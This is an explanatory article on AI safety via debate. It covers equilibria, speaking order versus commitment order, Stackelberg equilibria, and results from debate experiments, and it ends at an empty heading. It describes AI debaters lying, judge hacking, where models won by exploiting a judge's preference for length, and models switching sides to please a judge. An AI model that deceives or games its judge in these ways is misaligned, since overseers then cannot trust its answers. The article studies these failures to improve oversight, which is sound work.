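# Move order, Stackelberg equilibria and two-timescale training in AI debate

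## What is debate training, and what would it mean for it to reach an equilibrium?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI models on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the verdict sets each debater's reward. They hoped that training would push both models towards honesty, because an honest answer would win against a competent opponent. This hope is about where training settles, and game theory calls such a resting point an equilibrium.

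When people can do a task themselves, a model can learn by copying them. When they can't do it but can recognize success, as with a robot attempting a backflip, they can score the model's attempts. For harder tasks they can do neither, because the flaw in an answer may be too subtle for them to find, and the model is then rewarded for whatever looks right. Debate is a proposal for addressing this problem, which researchers call scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it with false results. Each of the agent's tasks would take a person five to fifteen days, so redoing the work to check it is hardly practical.

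### The game

The original version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, possibly the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

After training, the model can answer the question without a debate. In many later versions of debate, Alice gives and defends an answer, while Bob only criticises it or estimates whether its parts are true.

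Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and the judge can't tell whether somewhere else would be better. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. Stopping as soon as the judge feels sure would be a mistake, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third.

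The exchange leaves out nearly everything a guidebook would cover, such as how the beaches compare or that Alaska is pleasant in summer. If Alice had switched her answer and replied to Bali with "no, Hawaii", Bob should have won, since Bali was enough to beat Alaska. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree of possible arguments and replies, which is far too large to show anyone. A debate follows only one path through that tree, but each debater chooses the path on its own turns and gains by steering towards the opponent's weakest point. If Alaska survives the best attack a strong Bob can find, the attacks he passed over were presumably no better. Similarly, a novice who can count the final score of a Go game learns something about which player is stronger without understanding the moves.

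For example, suppose Alice claims that there are a certain number of primes below about a million. She also has to give the counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after twenty rounds a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. The judge has done some addition and one primality test instead of a million. This method works only if Bob can tell which count is false, and much of the later trouble with debate comes from arguments where he can't.

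Irving and colleagues generalise this into a theorem. With optimal play and enough rounds, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a modest amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time. A judge who checks a single model's answer can settle only problems in the smaller class NP. They call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve all of PSPACE.

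### From a verdict to a change in the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Once fixed, they determine what the model would say, or how likely it would be to say each thing, in any debate. This complete rule is the model's policy. Debate training runs many debates and, after each batch, adjusts the weights to make statements that led to wins more likely. This is ordinary reinforcement learning. In self-play, the model debates itself or a copy of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it improves.

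Arnesen, Rein and Michael, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained language models in this way and raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points without using correct answers as a training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem and Bob writes a short critique. A weaker model, whose weights never change, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward, r, is the fraction of votes that go to her, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

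One model plays both parts under different prompts, and roughly half of each batch trains it as Alice and the rest as Bob. The training procedure holds a debate fixed up to a randomly chosen turn, samples several alternative statements at that turn, and scores each by the verdict it leads to.

We can describe the contest with one payoff function, f(x, y), where x is Alice's weights and y is Bob's. Its value is Bob's gain and Alice's loss, averaged over many debates. Alice is trained to make f small and Bob to make it large. With the rewards that Kenton and colleagues use, f is Bob's average reward, so the debate with six votes for Alice contributes 0.25 to it. (Their rewards add up to one instead of zero, but the constant doesn't change what either player should do.) The sign convention follows *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan,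 2020), a mathematical treatment of games of this kind.

Each player can estimate how f would respond to a small change in its own weights. That slope is the gradient, written ∇ₓf for Alice and ∇ᵧf for Bob. Gradient descent-ascent moves both players a little at a time:

x ← x − η ∇ₓf(x, y)

y ← y + η ∇ᵧf(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Alice steps down the slope and Bob steps up it, both starting from the current weights. In a toy case with one weight each, f(x, y) = x² − y², they start at x = 1, y = 1 with η = 0.1. Alice's slope is 2x = 2, so x falls to 0.8. Bob's slope is −2y = −2, so y also falls to 0.8. The next step takes both weights to 0.64, and they keep shrinking towards zero.

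Real debate training involves billions of weights and estimates the slopes from a limited sample of debates. When one model plays both roles, x and y are the same numbers, so treating the players as separate is an idealisation.

### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

Hold Bob's weights still. The x that makes f smallest against them is Alice's best response. Likewise, Bob's best response to a fixed Alice is the y that makes f largest. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, x* and y*, that are best responses to each other:

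f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every x and every y.

The left-hand inequality means that Bob cannot gain by changing strategy alone, and the right-hand one means the same for Alice. In the toy case the equilibrium is (0, 0), where f is zero. If Bob alone moves away, f drops to −y², which is worse for him. If Alice alone moves away, f rises to x², which is worse for her.

In debate training, an equilibrium is between whole policies. Buhl and colleagues explicitly mean an equilibrium over model weights, not strategies in individual debates. At equilibrium, Bob may lose a particular debate, or even most debates, but no other set of weights would raise his average score against this Alice.

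The definition suggests a test, which is to freeze Alice, keep training Bob and see whether Alice's reward falls, then repeat with the roles swapped. Buhl and colleagues propose the half with Alice frozen, to check that Alice has not been avoiding strong strategies during training. Kenton and colleagues ran a simpler test that needed no further training. They set each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, and found that after about 40% of the run neither side was still gaining consistently on the other. They also saw no clear cycling. These results are what one would expect near an equilibrium, but they fall well short of showing one, because every opponent came from the same training run and there could be a much better Bob that the run never produced.

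### The central claim and the two hopes

A Nash equilibrium does not require honesty, since two debaters who exploit a gullible judge as well as anyone could would also be at one. Irving and colleagues link equilibrium to truth through a single claim about the debate game, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds for a given judge and a given kind of question is an empirical matter. If it does hold, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that some version of gradient descent, such as self-play, can find approximate equilibria and stay near them, and that debaters at equilibrium would be about as capable as models trained without safety measures.

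The argument for honest equilibria assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Suppose Alice wins some debates by lying. Bob then has a policy that exposes those lies and wins more often, so the pair is not at equilibrium. Once Bob plays that policy, Alice does better by telling the truth. Both steps also assume that Bob can find the lie and that the judge will believe the refutation.

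A small early experiment supports this. Irving and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar each declared a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Neither debater was a trained network. Both searched ahead through possible moves with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested whether honesty wins under strong play and did not test gradient training of the debaters.

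Judges of language are easier to fool. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that Bob's critiques grew long and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. Getting closer to equilibrium does not help when the judge's errors decide who wins there. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debate training as promising and the prevention of judge exploitation as an open challenge.

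There is less theoretical support for the hope that training finds an equilibrium. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the original paper, acknowledged that self-play had worked well in Go and other games but had no theoretical guarantee. The paper itself raised the concern that training could cycle, with honest debaters forgetting how to expose lies and lying becoming effective again. Jin and colleagues note that when payoffs are as irregular as a neural network's, a Nash equilibrium in fixed policies may not exist, and finding one is intractable in general.

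*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a positive result under generous assumptions. It treats debate as a repeated game whose moves are sentences, which are far too numerous to list. Each player has an oracle that returns the best response to the opponent's past play, with some random noise added. With these oracles, the record of play over time efficiently approaches an equilibrium of a somewhat looser kind than Nash's. But a language model in training is not such an oracle, and even if play averaged over the whole history is close to equilibrium, play from the final weights, which a company would deploy, may not be.

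In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make this objection most strongly. They argue that earlier theory mostly analysed the game for a judge whose standards the debaters already know, and that a winning honest strategy can exist without training ever finding it. In their model, the debaters have to learn the judge's standards from verdicts alone. They construct cases where debaters who oppose each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. These cases show that a model won't always learn honesty just because honesty is a winning strategy, though they don't show that debate training usually fails.

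In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on a debate protocol with theoretical guarantees of honesty. In their main run, Alice's policy hardly moved from its starting point, so learning failed long before the quality of the equilibrium could matter. They conclude that good incentives at equilibrium do not guarantee that a model can learn that equilibrium. But they used a one-billion-parameter model, noisy rewards and at most a hundred rounds of training, so it is hard to attribute the failure to debate in particular.

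A debater can go "first" in two senses. Turn order is the order in which the debaters speak within a single debate, and in the mathematics debates Alice always speaks before Bob. Commitment order depends on whose whole policy stays fixed while the other debater adapts to it. Bob can be first in this sense even if Alice opens every debate, because his policy can be frozen while her weights adjust to it.

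## Does it matter who speaks first in a debate?

Under perfect play, speaking later is usually an advantage, because a debater who has heard the other side can tailor their reply. Real judges are less predictable, as some favour the last speaker and others seem to favour the first.

### Working back from the last statement

Take the holiday debate again and cut it down to one argument each. Alice defends Alaska by talking about either the scenery or the price. Bob attacks it by bringing up either the cold or the cost of flights. Here are some invented chances that the judge sides with Alice:

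| | Bob: the cold | Bob: flights |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: scenery | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Alice: price | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If Alice speaks first, she has to consider how Bob would answer each opening. He would answer scenery with flights, which leaves her 0.2, and price with the cold, which leaves her 0.4. So she opens with price and gets 0.4. She can't get the 0.9 in the corner, because Bob would never choose the reply that gives it to her.

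In game theory, backward induction means starting at the last statement, working out what the last speaker would choose in every situation, treating those choices as settled, and then doing the same for each earlier statement in turn. In principle this solves a debate of any length, but the number of possible endings quickly becomes too large to work through. Language offers far more than ten options per turn, and even with only ten, a debate of six statements has a million possible endings.

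Now suppose Bob speaks first. If he brings up the cold, Alice answers with scenery and gets 0.9. If he brings up flights, she answers with price and gets 0.7, so he chooses flights. The arguments and the judge are the same, but speaking second raises Alice's chances from 0.4 to 0.7.

When the verdict is a plain yes or no, the same reasoning can be written in logic. Let H(q, x, y) be the verdict on question q after Alice says x and Bob says y, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. If Alice speaks first, she can force a win exactly when

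∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which reads "there is an x such that, for every y, Alice wins". If Bob speaks first, the condition becomes ∀y ∃x H(q, x, y) = 1: for every y there is some x that wins. This is easier to satisfy. There may be a key for every lock without there being one key that opens them all, and the debater who speaks first needs the master key.

Each further statement adds another quantifier. Irving and colleagues use this to place debate on the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes ranked by how many alternating quantifiers come before a quick check. A judge working alone can solve problems in P, the lowest level. With one statement from Alice, the judge can solve problems in NP, with a reply from Bob, problems at the second level (Σ₂P), and with n statements, problems at the nth. The PSPACE result follows from a standard theorem that any PSPACE problem can be written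 as a chain of alternating quantifiers followed by a quick check, where the length of the chain grows polynomially with the length of the question.

When the number of statements is fixed, who speaks first changes which questions a debate can settle. A two-statement debate that Bob opens settles questions in Π₂P, the counterpart of Σ₂P in which formulas start with "for every" instead of "there exists". At polynomial length the difference disappears, because the designers can always add an idle statement at the start.

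The gain from extra rounds depends on optimal play, and researchers have seen little of that gain in language models that are only prompted to debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on the judge's accuracy.

### Why the last word is worth having

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a stripped-down game that they call feature debate. The world is a list of facts, each statement truthfully reveals one of them, and the judge updates a numerical belief after each. One debater wants the final belief, b, to be high and the other wants it low. With one statement each, the comparison between the two orders is

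max over x of (min over y of b(x, y)) ≤ min over y of (max over x of b(x, y)).

The debater who wants a high number speaks first on the left and second on the right, and she never does worse by speaking second. The same holds for longer debates, but not for all games. In Go, an early stone is valuable in itself, so the rules compensate the second player with 6.5 extra points.

Speaking last can be an extreme advantage. Suppose the question is whether a list of 1s and 0s contains an odd number of 1s. The judge expects nearly every entry to be 0, but they are all 1s. Each time a debater reveals another 1, the judge confidently switches sides, expecting no more. Whoever speaks last wins, unless the debate is long enough for one debater to reveal the whole list. Irving and colleagues suggest checking for this pattern by asking for the judge's opinion partway through, because the debate isn't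 working if every statement still changes the verdict near the end.

Kovařík and Carey propose a related check, reversing the speaking order to see how much the judge's final belief changes. Suppose that belief is 0.3 when the debater arguing for a high number speaks first and 0.7 when she speaks second. In their model, every answer between 0.3 and 0.7 is then optimal to give. Even if the truth is exactly 0.5, a debater can be wrong by 0.2 without penalty. They conclude that a debate with a large order effect probably tracks the truth poorly.

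A small order effect doesn't guarantee a good verdict. When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, the order doesn't matter, because each debater presents the strongest evidence for their own side. Suppose the evidence for a claim has strengths 3 and 2, and the evidence against it has strengths 2, 1, 1 and 1, measured in log-odds so that strengths add up. The two sides cancel, so a judge who began at 50% and heard everything would end there. If each debater can make only two statements, the judge hears 5 in favour and 3 against, and ends at about 88% whoever starts.

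### The digit experiment

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits provides an early measurement of the second-speaker advantage. Irving and colleagues ran it with four pixels and with six. The judge was right only 48.2% of the time when shown four random pixels. The debaters saw the whole image but could reveal only lit pixels. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose pixels that made a 4 look like a 9. The debaters chose each move by searching 10,000 simulated continuations.

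In one version the liar had to name a false digit before play began, and the judge only compared that digit with the true one. This is precommitment. In the other version the liar named nothing and won if the judge's top guess was any of the nine wrong digits. The honest debater's win rates were:

| Pixels | Precommitment | Honest debater first | Honest debater second | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
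| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% | 17.4 |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% | 14.1 |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% | 2.9 |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% | 3.0 |

The honest debater did better going second in every row. Irving and colleagues explain why with a strategy-stealing argument. Suppose a debater has a strategy that always wins when going first. When going second, the same debater can still use it by ignoring the opponent's latest pixel at each turn. At the end, the judge sees a set of pixels that could have come from a game in which this debater went first, so the strategy still wins.

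The argument works because the judge looks only at which pixels are showing, not the order in which they appeared. In a spoken debate, by contrast, a rebuttal has to come after the claim it rebuts, and a judge may give more weight to whatever came first or last.

Precommitment cut the gap from about 17 and 14 points to about 3. Without it, a liar who moves last can look at the pixels already revealed and push the judge towards whichever wrong digit is now closest. A liar who has committed to a 9 can't switch to an 8 that may still persuade the judge, so seeing the opponent's last pixel is less useful. Irving and colleagues say precommitment helps honesty because the liar can't adapt, which would also explain why order matters less.

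Win rates close to 100% don't fully explain why the gap between going first and second shrank. Going second roughly doubled the honest debater's odds of winning without precommitment, but with precommitment it raised them by only 26% with four pixels and 36% with six. The conditions also favored the liar, who could try all nine false digits on each image and needed only one to succeed.

Overall, precommitment mattered far more than turn order. Averaged over both orders, it raised the honest debater's win rate with four pixels from 59.7% to 85.2%. Preventing a liar from changing the story therefore seems more useful than choosing who speaks first. But these debaters were search programs with very few legal moves, whereas a person or a language model can defend a vague claim by reinterpreting it later.

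### Ways to even out the order

Irving and colleagues suggest three remedies. One is for the debaters to make their statements simultaneously, each seeing only earlier rounds. In the Alaska table, this gives Alice 0.55, compared with 0.4 if she goes first and 0.7 if she goes second. To secure 0.55, she has to randomize, choosing scenery 30% of the time, while Bob splits his choices evenly. There is no longer a single best argument to learn, and they warn that such a game may be noisier and harder to learn.

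The judge could instead read two debates on the same question, one in each order, and decide who did better overall. This is fair to both debaters, but it doubles the reading, and debate is meant to save human attention.

The last suggestion is a handicap like the one in Go. It needs a judge who gives graded scores, and Irving and colleagues weren't sure how to ask people for them. A judge whose yes-or-no verdicts are noisy enough could also work. The model that votes eight times in the mathematics debates already provides such a scale. Somebody would still have to measure the advantage before correcting it, and it might change as the debaters improve.

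Choosing the order at random takes fewer resources than any of these, and Kovařík and Carey include it in their game. It makes the contest fair on average, but part of the reward in any single debate then depends on chance.

OpenAI's 2019 experiments with human debaters used simultaneous statements. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They worried that speaking first or last might give a debater an advantage, and that one debater might set the framework while the other was stuck attacking it. So both sides presented a positive case at the same time, and then each attacked the other's.

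Dishonest debaters were harder to hold to a claim in free-form debates, where they dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and later claimed to have meant whatever was convenient. Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has been said since, so a liar who hasn't settled the details in advance risks giving conflicting answers. This holds debaters to their claims in language roughly as naming a digit did in the pixel debates. The method suits software, which can be copied, but with human debaters the researchers had to approximate it, for example with teams of two.

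### What happens with language models and human judges

Order can affect a debate's outcome in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, a judge may prefer whichever answer appears first on the page, even if neither debater has seen the other's argument. Researchers call this position bias and can detect it by swapping the two answers and asking the judge again. Second, speaking order changes what each debater knows. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that if Bob has been replying to Alice, swapping their speeches would make the debate incoherent. Testing the reverse order therefore requires running a new debate.

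Position bias is well documented. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that some debate judges kept choosing answer A after the arguments had swapped places. The bias also appears in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a more recent test of language models as judges. When comparing pairs of responses, the models picked the first slot in both orders 15.0% of the time and the second slot in both orders 4.2% of the time. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed consistent when the order was reversed. These comparisons were not debates, and the bias was strongest in two small models.

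The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes a common fix for position bias, which is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found more position bias in debate than in their other set-ups, but running both orders did not significantly change average accuracy. They concluded that randomising the order was enough.

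They also compared debates in which Bob could see Alice's current argument with debates in which both wrote at once. Judge accuracy did not differ significantly, and they took the asymmetry to be unimportant. That conclusion seems premature. Alice and Bob were equally likely to have the correct answer, so a bias towards Bob would raise accuracy in half of the debates and lower it in the other half. A judge who is right 80% of the time when Bob is correct and 60% when Alice is correct still averages 70%, the same as an unbiased judge who is right 70% of the time in both cases.

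Win rates are more informative, and two studies of them suggest that speaking last is an advantage. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), GPT-3.5 as a judge significantly favoured the side that spoke last. Carro and colleagues had four models debate 145 moral and other subjective questions, with three turns each and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The second debater won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings.

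The design of that second study makes it hard to tell why the second speaker did well. The first debater chose which side to defend, and the second got the other one. Before choosing, the first debater read a description of a judge whose views clashed with its own, and models often switched sides to please this judge, although the real judge had no such views. The first debater was therefore often arguing a position it didn't hold, and the same study found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Some of the second speaker's success may also come from having the side Haiku favored, since on a typical question about 86% of Haiku's verdicts in these debates went to the same side.

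People may instead favor the first speaker. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates between language models about who was guilty in a detective story. Each side made three speeches. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. They therefore sided with the first speaker almost as often when that speaker was wrong (59%) as when that speaker was right (63%).

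This result would be alarming if it held up, but there were only four stories, and the speaking order never changed within a story. The accuser of the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the stories where that accuser spoke second happened to be harder, the result would look much the same. Still, a first-speaker advantage is plausible here, because the judges hadn't read the story and learned about the case from the opening speeches. Kovařík and Carey had noted that anchoring and framing could favour the first speaker in realistic debates.

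Early speakers also have more influence when models discuss a question among themselves without a judge. In *When Order Matters* (2026), a strong model working with two weaker ones had more influence on the group's majority answer when it spoke first than when it spoke last, and the group was also more accurate. The effect may fade in longer exchanges. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) covers all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. The first speaker shifted attitudes toward its own position in the early rounds, but attitudes had largely converged by the closing remarks. Because the agents in these studies influence one another, the results are limited evidence of who would persuade a separate judge.

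A constant advantage for one seat does little harm to training. If speaking last always gave Bob an extra tenth of the votes, f would rise by 0.1 everywhere but its slopes would stay the same, so neither debater would have any reason to behave differently. The last word does more harm when it helps some arguments more than others. Kovařík and Carey observe that a debater who knows the opponent can't reply can get away with much bolder claims, and training would reward those claims. In the mathematics debates, Bob can't go first because he needs a solution to criticise, so the order can't be swapped or randomised. Alice could instead be allowed to answer the critique, and Google DeepMind has tried adding a rebuttal round.

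## When does it matter which debater's policy is fixed first?

Commitment order matters when the debater who commits first has to leave a weakness that the other can exploit. If both debaters could choose any policy, the first to commit would not have to leave such a weakness, even in debates where speaking first is a serious handicap. Models with limited capacity often can't guard against every opposing policy, so the order can determine whether honesty is the better strategy.

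### Min-max and max-min

Suppose a developer freezes Alice's weights at x and then trains Bob until he does as well against her as he can. His payoff is maxᵧ f(x, y), the largest value that f takes for that x. If Alice has to commit in this way, her best choice is the x that makes Bob's maximum as small as possible. The result is the min-max value:

minₓ maxᵧ f(x, y).

If Bob commits first instead, Alice adapts to him, and he should choose the y that leaves him the most after she has done so. This gives the max-min value:

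maxᵧ minₓ f(x, y).

In both formulas, the operation on the left belongs to the player who commits first.

Committing second is never a disadvantage. To see why, pick any x′ and any y′. Then

minₓ f(x, y′) ≤ f(x′, y′) ≤ maxᵧ f(x′, y),

because Alice may improve on x′ on the left and Bob may improve on y′ on the right. This holds for every pair, including the y′ that makes the left side largest and the x′ that makes the right side smallest, so max-min is never greater than min-max. The inequality for single statements in feature debate has the same form, but here each player chooses everything they would say in every situation.

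The gap between min-max and max-min can be as wide as the payoff's full range. Suppose the payoff is f(x, y) = sin(x + y), where Alice picks the angle x to minimize f and Bob picks the angle y to maximize it. If Alice commits first, Bob can make the angles add up to π/2, which gives f its highest value, 1. If Bob commits first, Alice can make them add up to −π/2, which gives f its lowest value, −1. So min-max is 1, max-min is −1, and whoever commits first gets their worst possible result. Jin and colleagues use this function to show that even a smooth game may have no Nash equilibrium in fixed policies, since at any pair of angles at least one player would gain by changing theirs.

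### Leaders and followers

Game theorists call the player who commits first the leader and the other the follower. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment together with the follower's best response to it. When Alice leads, it is a pair (x*, y*) with

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ maxᵧ′ f(x, y′) for every x and every y.

The left-hand inequality is the same as in a Nash equilibrium and means that Bob can't do better against Alice's policy x*. For the right-hand inequality, a Nash equilibrium compares x* with Alice's alternatives while holding Bob's policy fixed, whereas a Stackelberg equilibrium compares it with each alternative after Bob has adapted to that alternative. As the Stackelberg leader, Alice may therefore pass up a policy that would beat Bob's current one, because Bob would adapt and beat it.

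A Stackelberg equilibrium exists whenever f is continuous and the weights stay within a closed, bounded range, but these conditions don't guarantee a Nash equilibrium. In the sine game, every commitment is equally bad for Alice, so any x together with Bob's reply to it is a Stackelberg equilibrium. But Jin and colleagues note that finding a Stackelberg equilibrium is also intractable in general.

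Training could at best come close to a Stackelberg equilibrium, so theorems about debate use an approximate version. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines an α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium by two conditions. For every commitment the leader could make, the follower's response must come within α of the best one available. The leader's actual commitment must also come within α of the best, given those responses. In the paper's main equilibrium theorem, Alice is the leader. With α = 0.05, if the best possible Bob would win 60% of debates against some Alice, the actual Bob must win at least 55% against her. The first condition is demanding because it applies to every possible Alice, including many that training would never produce.

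### When the order makes no difference

If a two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium, it doesn't matter who commits first. Once Alice commits to her equilibrium policy, Bob can't raise f above its equilibrium value, and if Bob commits to his, Alice can't lower f below that value. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the converse too, so min-max equals max-min exactly when a Nash equilibrium exists. This is true for any set of policies the players may choose from, including networks of a fixed size.

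They also prove an approximate version, in which the two values differ by at most 2ε if neither player can gain more than ε by changing policy alone. The freezing tests for equilibrium can therefore also limit how much commitment order could matter. If retraining Bob against a frozen Alice raises his average reward by at most 0.05, and retraining Alice against a frozen Bob raises hers by at most 0.05, then commitment order can change the payoff by at most 0.1. This bound is guaranteed only if retraining finds each debater's best response, and a failure to improve may only mean that the training was poor.

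By Sion's version of the minimax theorem, the two values must agree if f is convex in x and concave in y, and both sets of weights are closed, bounded and convex. The condition on f means, roughly, that the payoff is shaped like a bowl as Alice's weights vary and like a dome as Bob's do. The toy payoff x² − y² has this shape, and both orders lead to its equilibrium at (0, 0).

When the debaters are neural networks, the payoff is almost always nonconvex-nonconcave in their weights. For example, if one set of weights makes Alice honest and another makes her lie fluently, the weights halfway between them may produce gibberish, so the payoff can rise and fall several times along the line from one to the other. For nonconvex-nonconcave payoffs, min-max and max-min generally differ.

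Move order no longer affects the average payoff if each player commits to a probability distribution over policies and the follower sees the leader's distribution but not the policy drawn from it. This holds for any continuous f on closed, bounded sets. In the sine game, Alice can pick x = 0 or x = π with equal probability. Since sin(π + y) = −sin y, the average payoff is then zero whatever Bob does. Bob can do the same, so both orders give zero. Only the leader needs to randomise, because the follower can always do just as well with a single fixed policy.

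### A debate with two lies

The following debate is an illustration with invented numbers. Alice can answer honestly or tell one of two lies. Bob has only enough capacity to learn one refutation, so he can expose lie 1 or lie 2, but not both. Alice's chances of winning are:

| | Bob can refute lie 1 | Bob can refute lie 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Alice tells lie 1 | 0 | 1 |
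| Alice tells lie 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose first that neither debater can randomise. If Alice commits first, Bob learns to refute whichever lie she chose, so lying gives her 0. Honesty gives her 0.7, so she is honest. If Bob commits first, Alice tells the lie he can't refute and always wins. Only the order of commitment differs between the two cases. In terms of f, min-max is 0.3 and max-min is 0.

If both can randomise, Alice prefers honesty whoever leads. If she leads, she can tell each lie half of the time and win half of her debates, but honesty still gives her 0.7. If Bob leads, he can learn each refutation with probability one half, so that either lie wins only half of the time. Alice has no reason to lie as long as he learns each refutation at least 30% of the time.

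This good result depends on an honest Alice winning 0.7. Suppose the judge finds the truth hard to follow, and she wins only 0.4. If Alice leads and can't randomise, she will still be honest, since any lie would get her 0. But if she can randomise, she will mix the two lies and win 0.5. When Bob leads, he can't hold her below 0.5 either, so Alice now gets 0.5 and lies in either order. Making commitment order irrelevant therefore doesn't guarantee honesty, and in this case randomising removes the advantage honesty had when Alice committed first.

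The same calculation works for longer lists. If there are n equally good lies and Bob has room for k refutations, a liar who randomises wins 1 − k/n of her debates, so honesty is the better strategy only if an honest Alice wins more often than that. With twenty lies, she would need to win more than 75% of the time if Bob has room for five refutations, but only more than 25% if he has room for fifteen. When debaters can randomise, giving Bob room for more refutations favours honesty far more than changing who commits first.

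A language model picks its words partly at random, so Alice could tell lie 1 in half of her debates and lie 2 in the rest with a single set of weights. Bob can't mix his refutations in the same way, because his weights hold only one. If he is a single small model, an Alice who adapts to him will tell the lie he can't refute. To randomise Bob's refutations, the developer would need a pool of at least two models and draw one at random for each debate. Irving and colleagues mention pools of opponents from different stages of training as a partial remedy for cycling. They note that the first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used such a pool and that later versions managed without one.

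### Why taking turns isn't enough

Min-max and max-min need not differ just because the debaters speak in turn. Changing which debater commits to a policy first leaves the speaking order the same. In the holiday debate, Alice's chances were 0.4 when she spoke first and 0.7 when she spoke second, but those figures compare two games with different rules.

When Alice speaks first, a policy for Bob is more than one reply. It specifies a reply to each of her possible openings, so he has four policies to choose from. Alice's chances against each are:

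| Bob's policy | Alice: scenery | Alice: price |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cold | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Always flights | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| The cold against scenery, flights against price | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Flights against scenery, the cold against price | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If Alice commits first, she chooses price and gets 0.4, as before. If Bob commits first, he chooses the policy in the bottom row, and Alice can again get at most 0.4 against it. Min-max and max-min are equal, although Alice would still much rather speak second.

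The same is true of any finite debate in which both sides hear every statement and can use any policy. Backward induction finds the best reply in each possible situation, and a debater can combine these replies into one policy. Because this policy already covers every situation, the debater loses nothing by committing to it first. This is why Kovařík and Carey can give the argument phase of their debates a single value, which each debater can work out before choosing an answer to defend. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) makes the more general claim that in a two-player zero-sum game where nothing is hidden from the players, the policies that do best against a worst-case opponent are also the Nash equilibrium policies.

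But the collection of replies may not fit into Bob's weights. Suppose he can learn only one reply, which he then uses whatever Alice says. Only the top two rows of the table remain. If Alice commits first, she still gets 0.4. If Bob commits first, his better choice is to always bring up flights, and Alice gets 0.7 by talking about the price. These are the same numbers that came from swapping the speaking order, because Bob's reply no longer depends on what Alice said.

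Irving and colleagues made this point in a footnote to the original debate paper. A limited-capacity model can make a game of perfect information behave like one of imperfect information, in which players can't see everything that has happened. This is one of their two reasons for discussing Nash equilibria instead of optimal play. Later in the paper they suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which should make deliberate lies easy to detect, "if not to refute". That would help a Bob who doesn't know that Alice is lying, but not the Bob of the two-lies debate, who can already tell which lie she has told but lacks the capacity for the second refutation. If he had the capacity for both, he would use the one that fits, so lying would always fail and Alice would be honest under either commitment order, even if honesty won only 40% of the time.

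### How far can real networks close the gap?
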